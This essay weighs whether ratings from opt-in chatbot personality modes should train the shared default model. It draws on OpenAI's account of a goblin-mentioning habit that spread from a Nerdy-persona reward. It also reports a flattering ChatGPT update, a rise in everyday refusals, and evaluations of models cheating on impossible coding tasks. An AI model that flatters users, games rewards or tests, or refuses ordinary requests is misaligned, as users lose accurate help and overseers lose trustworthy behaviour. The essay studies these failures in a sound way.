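# Should feedback from opt-in personality modes be allowed to train the default model?

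## How feedback given in a personality mode can reach the default model

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have optional settings that change how they write. A personality mode is a setting that changes the assistant's tone or character. The default model is the assistant as it behaves for someone who has changed no settings. Many users rate replies, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and companies train later versions partly on those ratings. Mode feedback means the ratings and other reactions that people give while a personality mode or another optional feature is on. A company that collects mode feedback has to decide how much of it, if any, should also shape the default model, and under what conditions.

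Suppose a user sets ChatGPT to its Quirky personality and asks how photosynthesis works. In the sample answer on OpenAI's help page, photosynthesis is "the quiet alchemy plants perform while pretending to be ordinary greenery". The user enjoys this and clicks thumbs-up. Months later, a student using the default personality asks the next version of ChatGPT the same question. If the click was used in training, the student's answer may be a little more whimsical. One click has almost no effect, but training combines a great many of them. It is also hard to tell whether the user clicked because the answer explained the subject well, which would matter to the student too, or because it was funny, which might not.

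### The settings on offer

In September 2026 ChatGPT offered a default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI had withdrawn another, Nerdy, in March. Separate controls turn warmth, enthusiasm, emojis and the use of headers and lists up or down (OpenAI, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*). *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026), a late-October guide to ChatGPT's tone settings, says that most people have never opened them. Users can also write custom instructions, free text that applies to every chat, of up to 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*). Memory carries facts and preferences from one conversation into later ones. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has its own data settings.

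Anthropic and Google offer similar features under other names. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*, as it stood in May 2026, lists account-wide instructions, project-specific instructions, and "styles" that set the tone and format of replies. Since August, Claude has also shared one memory between ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for running tasks (McNeal, 2026, *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat*). Gemini users can save facts and preferences and have the assistant look back at past chats, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. They can also build "Gems", customized versions of Gemini with their own instructions (Google, *Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps*).

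A personality mode usually works through a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave. OpenAI has published part of the prompt for its Nerdy mode, which told the model to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human". Custom instructions seem to work similarly, since OpenAI tells programmers who want that effect to use the system message. Quirky and Default therefore use the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with different opening text.

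The name of the mode indicates only roughly how a given reply sounded. OpenAI notes that a saved memory that the user wants serious replies can override a personality's visible traits, and that code and email drafts mostly follow the task rather than the personality. Changing the personality also affects conversations already under way, so a single chat can contain replies written under more than one setting. To know which setting produced a rated reply, a company would have to record the settings for each reply.

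### From the click to a score

A thumbs-up or a choice between two replies shown side by side is explicit feedback, because the user means to judge the reply. Companies also infer implicit feedback from behaviour, such as how often people come back. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that flattered users and was withdrawn within days, mentions both. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Companies do not necessarily train on everything they observe. OpenAI's alignment researchers, for example, have AI models search past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, because this can point to possible misbehaviour, but they say they do not treat mood as something to optimize.

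When the Quirky user rates a reply, the company saves the reply and its context. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the entire conversation may be used for training, but does not specify whether the record includes the chosen personality. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user rates a reply, Anthropic stores the whole conversation, including any custom styles or conversation preferences, and removes the link to the user's identity before using it. For its business products, Anthropic also stores model settings. Google's August 2026 notice for Gemini covers data from the supplemental features that people choose to use, and allows Google to use the data it collects to improve its generative models.

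OpenAI then filters its training data to reduce the amount of personal information and leave out chats that the user marked as temporary. Anthropic also leaves out incognito chats. Neither company's data page describes a filter that sorts ratings by personality mode.

The ratings then have to become numbers. The common method is to train a reward model, a separate model that learns from human judgements to predict how good people would find a reply. Its usual training data are pairs. Someone compares reply a with reply b to the same prompt x, and the reward model r gives each reply a score such that

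P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a curve that turns any number into a probability. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training moves the scores so that the choices people really made become more probable, and surprising choices move them further. If the reward model gave a 20% chance to the reply that the person went on to choose, that choice pushes on the gap eight times as hard as one to which it had given 90%. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the preference pairs, but the pairs have the same form.

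A thumbs-up rates a single reply without comparing it to another. A developer can train the reward model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up, or can pair liked replies with disliked ones to similar prompts. OpenAI disclosed that its April 2025 update added a reward signal (a score used to train the model to produce higher-scoring replies more often) based on thumbs data, but it did not explain how it turned the thumbs into scores.

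Information about the setting can be lost at this point, depending on what the developer puts into x. If x contains the mode's system prompt as well as the question, the reward model can learn that playful answers please people who asked for playfulness. If x contains only the question, the reward model can't distinguish those people from other users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Quirky users prefer a playful account of photosynthesis to a plain one 80% of the time, and default users prefer it 40% of the time. A reward model that sees the system prompt can fit both groups, scoring the playful answer about 1.4 higher than the plain one in the mode and about 0.4 lower outside it. If the system prompt is removed and a quarter of the comparisons come from Quirky users, the pooled preference is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%, and the fitted gap is zero. The playful answer then scores as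 well as the plain one for everybody, although most default users prefer the plain one.

Thumbs data can be a more biased measure of user preferences than paired comparisons. ChatGPT writes in its Quirky manner mainly for people who picked Quirky, so most ratings of that manner come from people who already wanted it. Few default users get such a reply and can give it a thumbs-down.

The same thing can happen with memory and custom instructions, where it affects content as well as tone. Google gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example of something to save. If a user with that memory likes a lentil stew recipe, and the record reaches the reward model without the memory, the reward model learns that lentil stew is a good answer for anyone who asks what to cook. An instruction typed into the chat carries less of this risk because it stays in the record as part of the conversation.

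Companies can keep the setting attached to the feedback. OpenAI says it uses information from custom instructions to teach the model to adapt to them "without overdoing it", and it is hard to see how training could teach that from examples with the instructions removed. Anthropic stores the style with the rating. But neither company's published account covers whether the setting is fed to a reward model.

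### From the score to the next model

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the scores to change the model. OpenAI says that during training it gives the model a prompt, has it write responses (called rollouts), rates them using the reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. Several reward signals are used at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the reply, and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI says the relative weighting of these signals affects the result, but it has not published the weights.

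A Quirky user's rating can first reach the student model during RL. A company can apply a "users like this" score to default prompts as well as to prompts in the mode where it collected the ratings. If it does, and Quirky ratings have raised the score of whimsical metaphors, the student model earns reward for using them in its default replies.

The rollouts can also be used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example replies. OpenAI's examples come from humans or existing models, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) confirms that they include rollouts from RL. A model can therefore learn to imitate replies that its predecessor wrote during training.

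The personality setting can be lost again at this stage. A saved rollout includes at least the user's prompt and the reply. If the company also saves the system prompt, SFT teaches the new model to write whimsically when that system prompt is present. If the company drops it, the model learns from the same reply to write whimsically by default, when nobody has asked for it. Developers sometimes drop a prompt deliberately, in a technique called context distillation. They generate replies with a long prompt and then train on the replies without it, so that the model behaves as if the prompt were always there. Dropping a mode's system prompt by accident would have the same effect. OpenAI has said that it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT‑5.5, but not whether those examples still had their system prompts.

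The new model then generates its own rollouts, and some of those may be used to train the next model. An SFT example can contain a style of writing without any record of the rating that first encouraged it, so deleting the old ratings to undo their effect would not remove the example.

Mode feedback can also affect the default model without entering training. OpenAI uses pre-launch trials to help decide which candidate model to release, and in April 2025 trial users' good reactions outweighed the doubts of some expert testers. OpenAI describes the trial results as aggregate metrics and does not say whether it separates users with default settings from those who have customized theirs. If it combines the two groups, people with customized settings help choose the model that everyone gets.

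### Ratings, designed rewards and saved replies

Behaviour can spread from a personality mode to the shared model in three ways, which discussions often conflate. First, the company can train on users' ratings of replies in the mode. Second, it can train with a reward it designed to strengthen the mode's personality, without user ratings. Third, it can save replies written in the mode and train later models to imitate them. The third way can be combined with either of the others, since the company may use users' ratings or its own reward scores to choose which replies to save.

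The effect of a rule depends on how behaviour from a mode reaches the default model. Between late 2025 and spring 2026, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI traced it to a reward it had designed for the Nerdy personality and applied only under the Nerdy prompt. It thinks that reusing model-written replies in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then reinforced the habit. This is a case of leakage, in which behaviour rewarded only in a mode also appears outside it. OpenAI does not name users' ratings as a cause, and a ban on training with feedback from the mode would have left both the Nerdy reward and the goblin habit in place.

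The flattering update of April 2025 used users' ratings, and OpenAI believes they probably contributed to the problem. Those were thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT in general, and OpenAI has not said what share came from people using custom instructions or other optional features, or whether the training data recorded those settings. OpenAI has documented a designed reward whose effects spread beyond a personality mode and, separately, user ratings that probably helped make the shared model worse. It does not report in either account that ratings given in a personality mode changed the default model. This mechanism is plausible at every step, but the case for it rests on reasoning from how the pipeline works and on analogy with these two episodes.

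## The case for using it to train the default model

Few authors address personality modes directly, so the case for sharing mode feedback with the default model has to rely on general arguments for training on user feedback. OpenAI tells users that sharing their content makes its models better at users' own problems and also helps the models "improve their general capabilities and safety". Anthropic's 2025 *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* told users that allowing training would help future Claude models with coding, analysis and reasoning, "ultimately leading to better models for all users".

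Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." In a live comparison, training on real reactions increased the edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. By this reasoning, a programmer who likes the Cynical personality is also a real user, and a company that discards that person's reactions wastes information.

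### Faults that users notice and models miss

If a Quirky user tells ChatGPT that it got the chemistry of photosynthesis wrong, the correction is just as useful to a student on the default personality. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much such messages add to what a model can work out alone. They used a model to search public collections of real conversations for places where users complained about a reply or corrected it. Another model then revised each reply twice, once with the user's message and once without it, and a stronger model checked whether each revision resolved the issue. Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, resolved it in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without. Qwen3-8B, a small model, resolved it in 53% with the feedback and 26% without.

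This comparison is somewhat biased towards the revisions made with feedback, because the checker tests whether the reply did what the user wanted, and only those revisions were made using the user's request. Human reviewers also agreed only weakly with the checker on real conversations, with a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

In a second experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model plant definite errors in good replies, for example by reversing a cause and its effect or deleting a detail needed for safety. The large model repaired 86.3% of these replies unaided and 95.6% when simulated feedback explained the fix. Telling the models only that the reply was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, raised the large model's rate to 89.7% and the small model's from 49.2% to 59.5%. Human reviewers agreed with the checker much better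 than in the first experiment (kappa 0.81).

A company could try to do without users by having an AI model judge the replies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this on real conversations in which only the revision made with feedback had resolved the issue. They showed an AI judge both revisions without the feedback, and it preferred the corrected one in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The results with planted errors may partly explain this. A model was worse at judging repairs of faults that it could not have fixed unaided, and the judge tended to favour changes of style over changes of substance. So a company that replaced its Quirky users with an AI judge to keep their taste out of the default model might introduce the judge's own bias towards style and lose the users' corrections.

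The same study also contains a finding against unrestricted sharing. A model judged that only 47.9% of the users' feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the model's decisions in a sample of 165. In one excluded conversation, a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan, which is no reason to give everyone a vegan recipe. The 47.9% figure comes from chats in general, and the share could well be lower in a personality mode, where people have already said that they want something unusual. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their main test on feedback that had passed this filter, after also removing all praise. Their results therefore support learning from corrections, but not from praise such as a thumbs-up for a good joke.

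They tested revision at the moment of answering and did no training, although they expect the benefit to carry over. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did train on such messages. Their method looks back at each reply after the user has responded to it. For every token (a word or part of a word) in the reply, the model computes

log P(token | conversation, user's next message) − log P(token | conversation)

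A negative number means the model would have been less likely to write that token if it had known what the user would say next, and training then makes the token less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. The method penalizes the extra words but not the "YES".

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 real conversations selected because they contained feedback. The model improved on all five main tests. For example, its instruction-following score rose from 83.9 to 85.0 and its creative writing score from 13.7 to 16.2. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained on two tests but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding questions. Training Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen conversations instead gave smaller gains and a small loss on the hard questions. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary users'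 reactions can improve a shared model, at least a small one.

But the method learns tastes as readily as corrections. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked short, casual summaries written for beginners. After 50 interactions, the simulated user preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time. Likewise, when someone asks for an email in a more formal tone, the method penalizes words such as "Hey". A developer who applied it to mode feedback would teach the default model both the corrected chemistry and the whimsy, unless the developer separated them first.

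Users can also correct only the mistakes they can see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had very small models work on simulated tasks by day and train each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In a customer-service test, the simulated customer saw the conversation but not whether the task had actually been done. A separate model read the customer's reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Real users may be less polite, but they often can't tell whether the model succeeded either. A programmer soon finds out whether the code runs, but someone who enjoys a funny explanation of photosynthesis may never learn that it is wrong, and their thumbs-up rewards the error as well as the humor.

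### Lessons that spread from a narrow setting

Sharing might help default users even when the feedback concerns questions they never ask. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's RL training with conversations about health, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and care about risks. The other 95% matched the training of a comparison model. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Fourteen of the gains were statistically significant, as was one decline. On a test of whether models cheat when given impossible coding tasks, the score (higher is better) rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although none of the health conversations involved code.

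A personality mode is also a narrow setting. If feedback from people using the Candid personality taught a model to admit its mistakes, the default model might become more honest too. Earlier research showed that harmful behaviour can spread from a narrow setting in the same way, so the argument depends on what the training rewards.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this in a version of the experiment that covered many subjects. They kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the beneficial traits. The original reward had significantly improved results on seven of ten evaluations, but this one significantly improved none, so the conversations alone were not enough. This weakens the analogy with mode feedback, because a user's rating is arguably closer to a general helpfulness score than to a checklist for honesty. Researchers designed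 all the rewards in this study, and none came from user ratings. The model trained on many subjects also refused more everyday requests, an unwanted increase from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Feedback that looks more like a user's can also improve answers on subjects it didn't cover. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated users who asked maths questions and pointed out errors in the answers, with remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but did not supply the right answer. The model rewrote its solutions, and the researchers trained it to prefer the rewrites. Its average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 26.3% to 33.1%, even though the training conversations were only about maths.

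*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing personality modes. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, with a randomly chosen persona in the system prompt for each problem. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. They then tested the model on harder problems under 16 personas not used in training, and compared it with a model trained the same way without personas.

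| Result | Trained without personas | Trained with many personas |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the worst persona | 34.0% | 41.0% |
| Average accuracy | 46.8% | 47.1% |
| Accuracy under the worst persona divided by accuracy under the best | 0.675 | 0.818 |
| Consistency in role-play | 3.06 | 3.41 |

Training under many personas hardly changed the model's average maths performance, but made it depend much less on which persona the model was playing. The model also stayed in character better. What it learned about getting the right answer was evidently not tied to one personality.

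Oh and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model of style. If s is a style of reply, then training changes how often the model uses it according to

new share of s ∝ old share of s × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ(s)]

where μ(s) is the chance that a reply in that style earns the reward, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The formula also shows why a corrected fact and a liking for jokes behave differently. Take invented numbers, with e^(1/β) equal to 10 and a model that starts out playful half the time and plain half the time. If playful and plain replies are equally likely to be correct, a reward for correctness multiplies both by the same factor, and the mix stays at half and half. Now reward the replies that users like, and suppose that Quirky users like 80% of the playful ones and 40% of the plain ones. The factors become 8.2 and 4.6,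 and the playful share rises to 64%.

Rewarding correct answers can therefore improve the model in every mode without making it more playful, as long as playful replies are no more accurate than plain ones. Rewarding the model for being liked makes it more playful wherever the training applies. The formula does not predict how much of that added playfulness would appear without the Quirky prompt.

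### Whose preferences the default reflects

If the default model doesn't learn from users, the tastes of paid annotators and the company's own staff will still shape it. Jin and colleagues object that annotators judge isolated replies in artificial conditions, and that the resulting data "reflect the opinions and heuristics of annotators" but do not capture what real users want over time. Real users give plenty of feedback. In WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, 26.51% of users' messages were renewed attempts that included some feedback on the previous reply, while only 1.25% were praise. Companies have also used plainer signs of approval, as Meta did when it trained a model on users' Love reactions.

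Excluding mode feedback would leave out people who changed the settings because the default did not suit them. Someone who finds ChatGPT long-winded, for example, may switch to the Efficient personality, still get padded answers from time to time, and give them a thumbs-down. If the company ignores that feedback, the default model is trained instead on ratings from people who were content enough to keep it or who never found the settings. Those ratings will tend to favor the default as it is. This is a good argument against a blanket exclusion, though nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is.

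Jin and colleagues found that training on conversations from 1,268 people gave better results than training on the same amount of data from 10 people. That supports collecting feedback from many people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would still have a very wide sample after leaving out everyone with a personality mode switched on. It would lose certain kinds of people, and the experiment did not vary which kinds were included.

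A company that learns from users still exercises its own judgement. Jin and colleagues found that much of the feedback was of poor quality or conflicted with the user's earlier requests. When they trained on it unfiltered, the model gained only 2.5 points on their user-based evaluation and 3.3 on standard tests. When they used a reward model to filter out the weaker examples, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points. Whoever chose that reward model had a large say in which users' corrections counted.

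Representing users fairly would not necessarily make the default more playful. From the chat histories of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues inferred that 4.9% preferred casual, friendly and humorous replies and 84.5% preferred serious, formal ones. A default model that gave these people equal weight would be mostly serious. Counting every rating of a Quirky reply as a vote on the default's tone would instead favour the people who chose that mode, who get playful replies whatever happens to the default. But if the company also excludes their factual corrections, everyone else gets the uncorrected answers.

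Jin and colleagues gave the model a summary of each user's preferences during training, to avoid mixing up different people's preferences. They tested it on standard questions without a summary, which is roughly the position of a default user. On AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares replies, the model won 77.9% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 77.0% for a model trained with a reward that did not account for individual preferences. On a second test, Arena-Hard, the scores were 64.3 and 64.4. Learning from individual preferences had not made the model worse for people who had expressed none. Without the correction for length, the AlpacaEval figures were 83.4% and 73.3%. The correction offsets the judge's bias toward long replies, so the model trained on individual preferences was probably writing longer replies, even for users who had not asked for them.

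## The case for keeping it out

Training can have stranger side effects than longer replies. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for the Nerdy personality, and the habit reached people who had never selected that personality. This episode supports keeping mode feedback away from the default model, but only indirectly, because the reward did not come from users' ratings.

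### How the goblins spread

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT‑5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

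OpenAI accepts that the model's goblin habit may have started before GPT‑5.1, and Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year. In any case, the model must have mentioned goblins occasionally before the reward took effect, because RL can only reinforce what appears in rollouts.

With GPT‑5.4, in March 2026, mentions rose again, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. Replies in the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the replies gives the relative rate:

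(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

A Nerdy reply contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as a reply in any other setting. The system prompt was part of the reason, since it included an instruction to undercut pretension "through playful use of language". But mentions also seemed to increase from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that its personality training was strengthening the habit.

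OpenAI's staff used Codex to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to replies containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unrelated to these words would have scored those replies higher in roughly half the datasets by chance. The 76.2% figure does not measure how much higher the scores were, but even a small advantage can matter when training applies it repeatedly.

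This explained the goblins in Nerdy replies but not in other replies. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. To use invented numbers, if mentions rose from 10 to 30 per thousand replies with the prompt, they rose from about 1 to 3 per thousand without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the mode to the model's other replies.

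OpenAI thinks that its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then created a feedback loop. Rollouts that mentioned goblins became SFT examples, which made the model use the word even more in later rollouts. A search of GPT‑5.5's SFT data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality on 17 March and moved people who had chosen it to the default personality. In its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI told users that the change would "simplify options and improve response quality", without mentioning goblins. Mentions of goblins in GPT‑5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data.

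By then GPT‑5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT‑5.4. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, pigeons and all other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". According to Gizmodo, it appeared twice in the prompt. The instruction only suppressed the habit, which remained in the model's weights, and OpenAI later published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

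### What OpenAI measured

The parallel rise during training is the most direct evidence of leakage, because the reward never applied to replies without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI does not describe a comparison model trained the same way but without the Nerdy reward, so something else in training could have raised both rates. The audit makes that less likely. Controlled experiments can test the mechanism more directly. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), for example, reports experiments that trained goblin mentions under one system prompt and checked for them under others.

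It is less clear how much the leakage affected people on the default personality. OpenAI also compared how often GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4 mentioned goblins in each ChatGPT personality:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | GPT‑5.4's rate as a multiple of GPT‑5.2's |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | fell | below 1 |

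These increases are far from equal, which seems to conflict with the training result. But the training result tracks one model's replies with and without a particular prompt, while the table compares two released models that were talking to different groups of people, probably about different things. The default personality also has its own system prompt, which may have reduced mentions of goblins. The 64% figure is the better guide to the effect on ordinary users. It is a noticeable increase in something that was presumably rare before.

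None of these figures measures ratings. The factor of 78 describes what the model wrote, and Nerdy users may have liked or disliked the goblins. OpenAI does not say that their ratings caused the habit. Its account is good evidence that a training signal confined to one mode can change replies elsewhere, but it does not address whether ratings would have the same effect. In principle they could, because a reward model trained on Nerdy users' ratings would also score every rollout. If those users tended to enjoy creature metaphors, the reward model could favour such metaphors as consistently as the designed reward did.

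### A rating depends on the character

A user who rates a reply in a personality mode is judging it partly against the character they chose. Suppose someone selects Cynical and asks ChatGPT to look over a business plan. The reply jokes that the plan will lose their savings, and the user laughs and clicks thumbs-up. The user has rated the reply as good for a cynical character, but the company needs to know whether it would be good for someone who wanted ordinary advice.

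Negative ratings have the same problem. OpenAI wrote of ChatGPT's ratings in general that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". A user of the Cynical personality may give a thumbs-down because the reply was too kind. Training the default model to avoid such replies would make it harsher towards people who never chose that personality.

Recording the mode alongside the rating does not remove the difficulty. Suppose that a reply's appeal is the sum of its general quality q and its fit f with the mode m. Then, in the Bradley–Terry model,

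P(a preferred to b in mode m) = sigmoid([q(a) − q(b)] + [f(a, m) − f(b, m)])

If Cynical users prefer a biting reply to a tactful one 60% of the time, the total gap between the replies is about 0.4. The biting reply could be 0.4 better in general quality and no different in fit, or 0.5 worse in quality and 0.9 better in fit. Both explanations predict 60%, so more ratings of these two replies by Cynical users wouldn't show which is right. If default users judge by quality alone, they would prefer the biting reply 60% of the time under the first explanation but only 38% under the second.

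The company could settle the matter by showing both replies to default users, but then it could train the default model on their answers and would not need the Cynical ratings for this. This is a strong argument against using bare ratings from a single mode. It is weaker where users of very different modes agree. If people using Cynical, Friendly and Efficient all prefer the same reply, they are unlikely to prefer it because it fits one character. The argument is also weaker for written corrections, such as a Cynical user's remark that the business plan's tax rate is wrong.

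Some critics distrust thumbs-ups even without a personality mode. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, responded to OpenAI's account of its flattering April 2025 update by warning that including thumbs-up data at all was risky: "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong." His warning covers ChatGPT ratings in general, so it supports excluding mode feedback only as part of a much wider exclusion. The case for singling out modes depends on the argument that a chosen character makes each rating more ambiguous.

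### People who never chose the mode

A Nerdy user who tired of goblins could switch to another personality. Default users had not chosen a personality, so they had no setting to turn off. The table above shows that goblin mentions rose for them but fell for people who had selected Efficient or Professional. To get a plainer assistant, default users would have had to go into the settings, which most people have apparently never opened.

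The effects can also reach people outside ChatGPT. Users of Codex, a coding tool, saw references to goblins. OpenAI also offers many of its models through an API, which lets other companies build the models into their own products, and it applied its May 2026 update of GPT‑5.5 Instant's style to both ChatGPT and the API. If a habit from a personality mode gets into a shared model, it can appear in another company's customer-service chat, where the customer has no personality menu.

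Goblins did little harm to people who had not chosen the personality mode. A default model that had picked up some of the Cynical personality's manner could do them more harm, for example when someone asks whether a failed exam has ruined their prospects. A company that shares such feedback therefore burdens these people for little benefit, since users who chose the mode already have the manner they like.

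Opponents of sharing feedback between modes can reasonably ask that the people whose judgements shape the default model be judging replies meant for default users. A company can instruct its paid annotators to do that, but someone using the Quirky mode who clicks thumbs-up has no reason to think about anyone else. Opponents can't reasonably demand that default users approve every influence on the model, since those users didn't choose the tastes of OpenAI's staff or annotators either.

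Excluding a small mode would also remove little data. If Nerdy users rated replies as often as everyone else, leaving them out would have removed 2.5% of the ratings and increased the random error in an average by about 1.3% (1/√0.975 ≈ 1.013). This calculation doesn't account for how Nerdy users may differ from other users, which matters if they chose the mode because the default served them badly. Much more data would be lost if the rule covered every optional feature. ChatGPT's memory, for instance, now updates automatically for some subscribers, and a company that ignored ratings from everyone with saved memories might exclude many of its most regular users.

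In January 2026, OpenAI introduced Health, an optional, separate space in ChatGPT for medical and wellness conversations, and said it would not use those conversations to train its foundation models. This shows that a company can keep one feature's conversations out of its training data. The reasons for excluding Health conversations don't carry over to personality modes, though, because medical records raise privacy concerns that a preference for jokes does not.

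### Changes that a word search would miss

The goblins were easy to find once someone looked for them, but *The Goblins Are the Paperclips*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most leakage will be harder to see. The title refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything available into them. The post finds a milder form of the same mechanism in OpenAI's account, in which training rewards a narrow goal, the model finds a shortcut that satisfies the reward, and the shortcut spreads to settings where nobody wanted it. It does not claim that goblins are dangerous. The mechanism requires only reward signals and shared weights, so a more intelligent model could still be affected.

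According to the post, OpenAI noticed the habit "because the proxy compressed into a single noun". Other rewards might change how often a model uses its tools, how it formats answers, how confident it sounds or how it frames an ambiguous question. The post infers that leakage is probably much more common than the known cases suggest. It is reasonable to think leakage is more common, since people mostly report what they can see, but nobody can work out the true rate from one conspicuous example.

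Candour and caution are traits without a telltale word. Suppose that people using the Friendly personality reward replies that go easy on their plans, and that the rate at which the default model points out serious flaws falls from 60% to 55%. A company would need judgements on about 1,500 replies from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI could easily afford this, but somebody would first have to suspect the change and then decide which flaws were serious enough to mention.

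OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its evaluations would not catch everything, and that real-world use helps it spot subtle changes in tone or style. Default users may therefore encounter a problem before the company does. Even a mistaken setting, which is much easier to reverse than a habit acquired in training, can last for weeks. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally lowered GPT‑5.2's Extended thinking setting, which gives the model more time to reason before it answers, and did not restore it until 4 February.

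The goblin habit took longer to deal with, although anyone could find it by searching for the word. About four months passed between the first count in November and the retirement of Nerdy in March, and by then GPT‑5.5 was already in training. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data, so the LessWrong post is unfair to describe the repair as asking the model nicely to stop. But those measures came too late for GPT‑5.5. A company that never trains the shared model on a mode's feedback does not have to catch such a habit before it trains the next one.

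### The reply that the reward was at fault

Supporters of sharing can answer that the goblins came from a badly designed reward and a late audit. The reward was poor even for the Nerdy personality, since a playful science teacher has little reason to mention goblins 40 times as often as before. OpenAI exposed the flaw by comparing replies with and without a suspicious word, and it could have done so before training. The same check works on a reward model trained on users' ratings. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, saying that the investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing models' behaviour and fixing problems at the source.

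This explanation of the goblins is largely right. It is less reassuring about candour or caution, because an audit tests only for the traits that someone has thought to include. Ratings are also harder to inspect than a designed reward, because researchers know what they meant the reward to encourage and can check whether it does, while the reasons behind users' ratings are mostly unrecorded.

The reply also points to a weakness in the simplest form of exclusion, which is to use Quirky feedback only to improve Quirky. OpenAI used the Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt, and the habit spread anyway. Restricting ratings in the same way could have the same result if Quirky and the default personality share weights.

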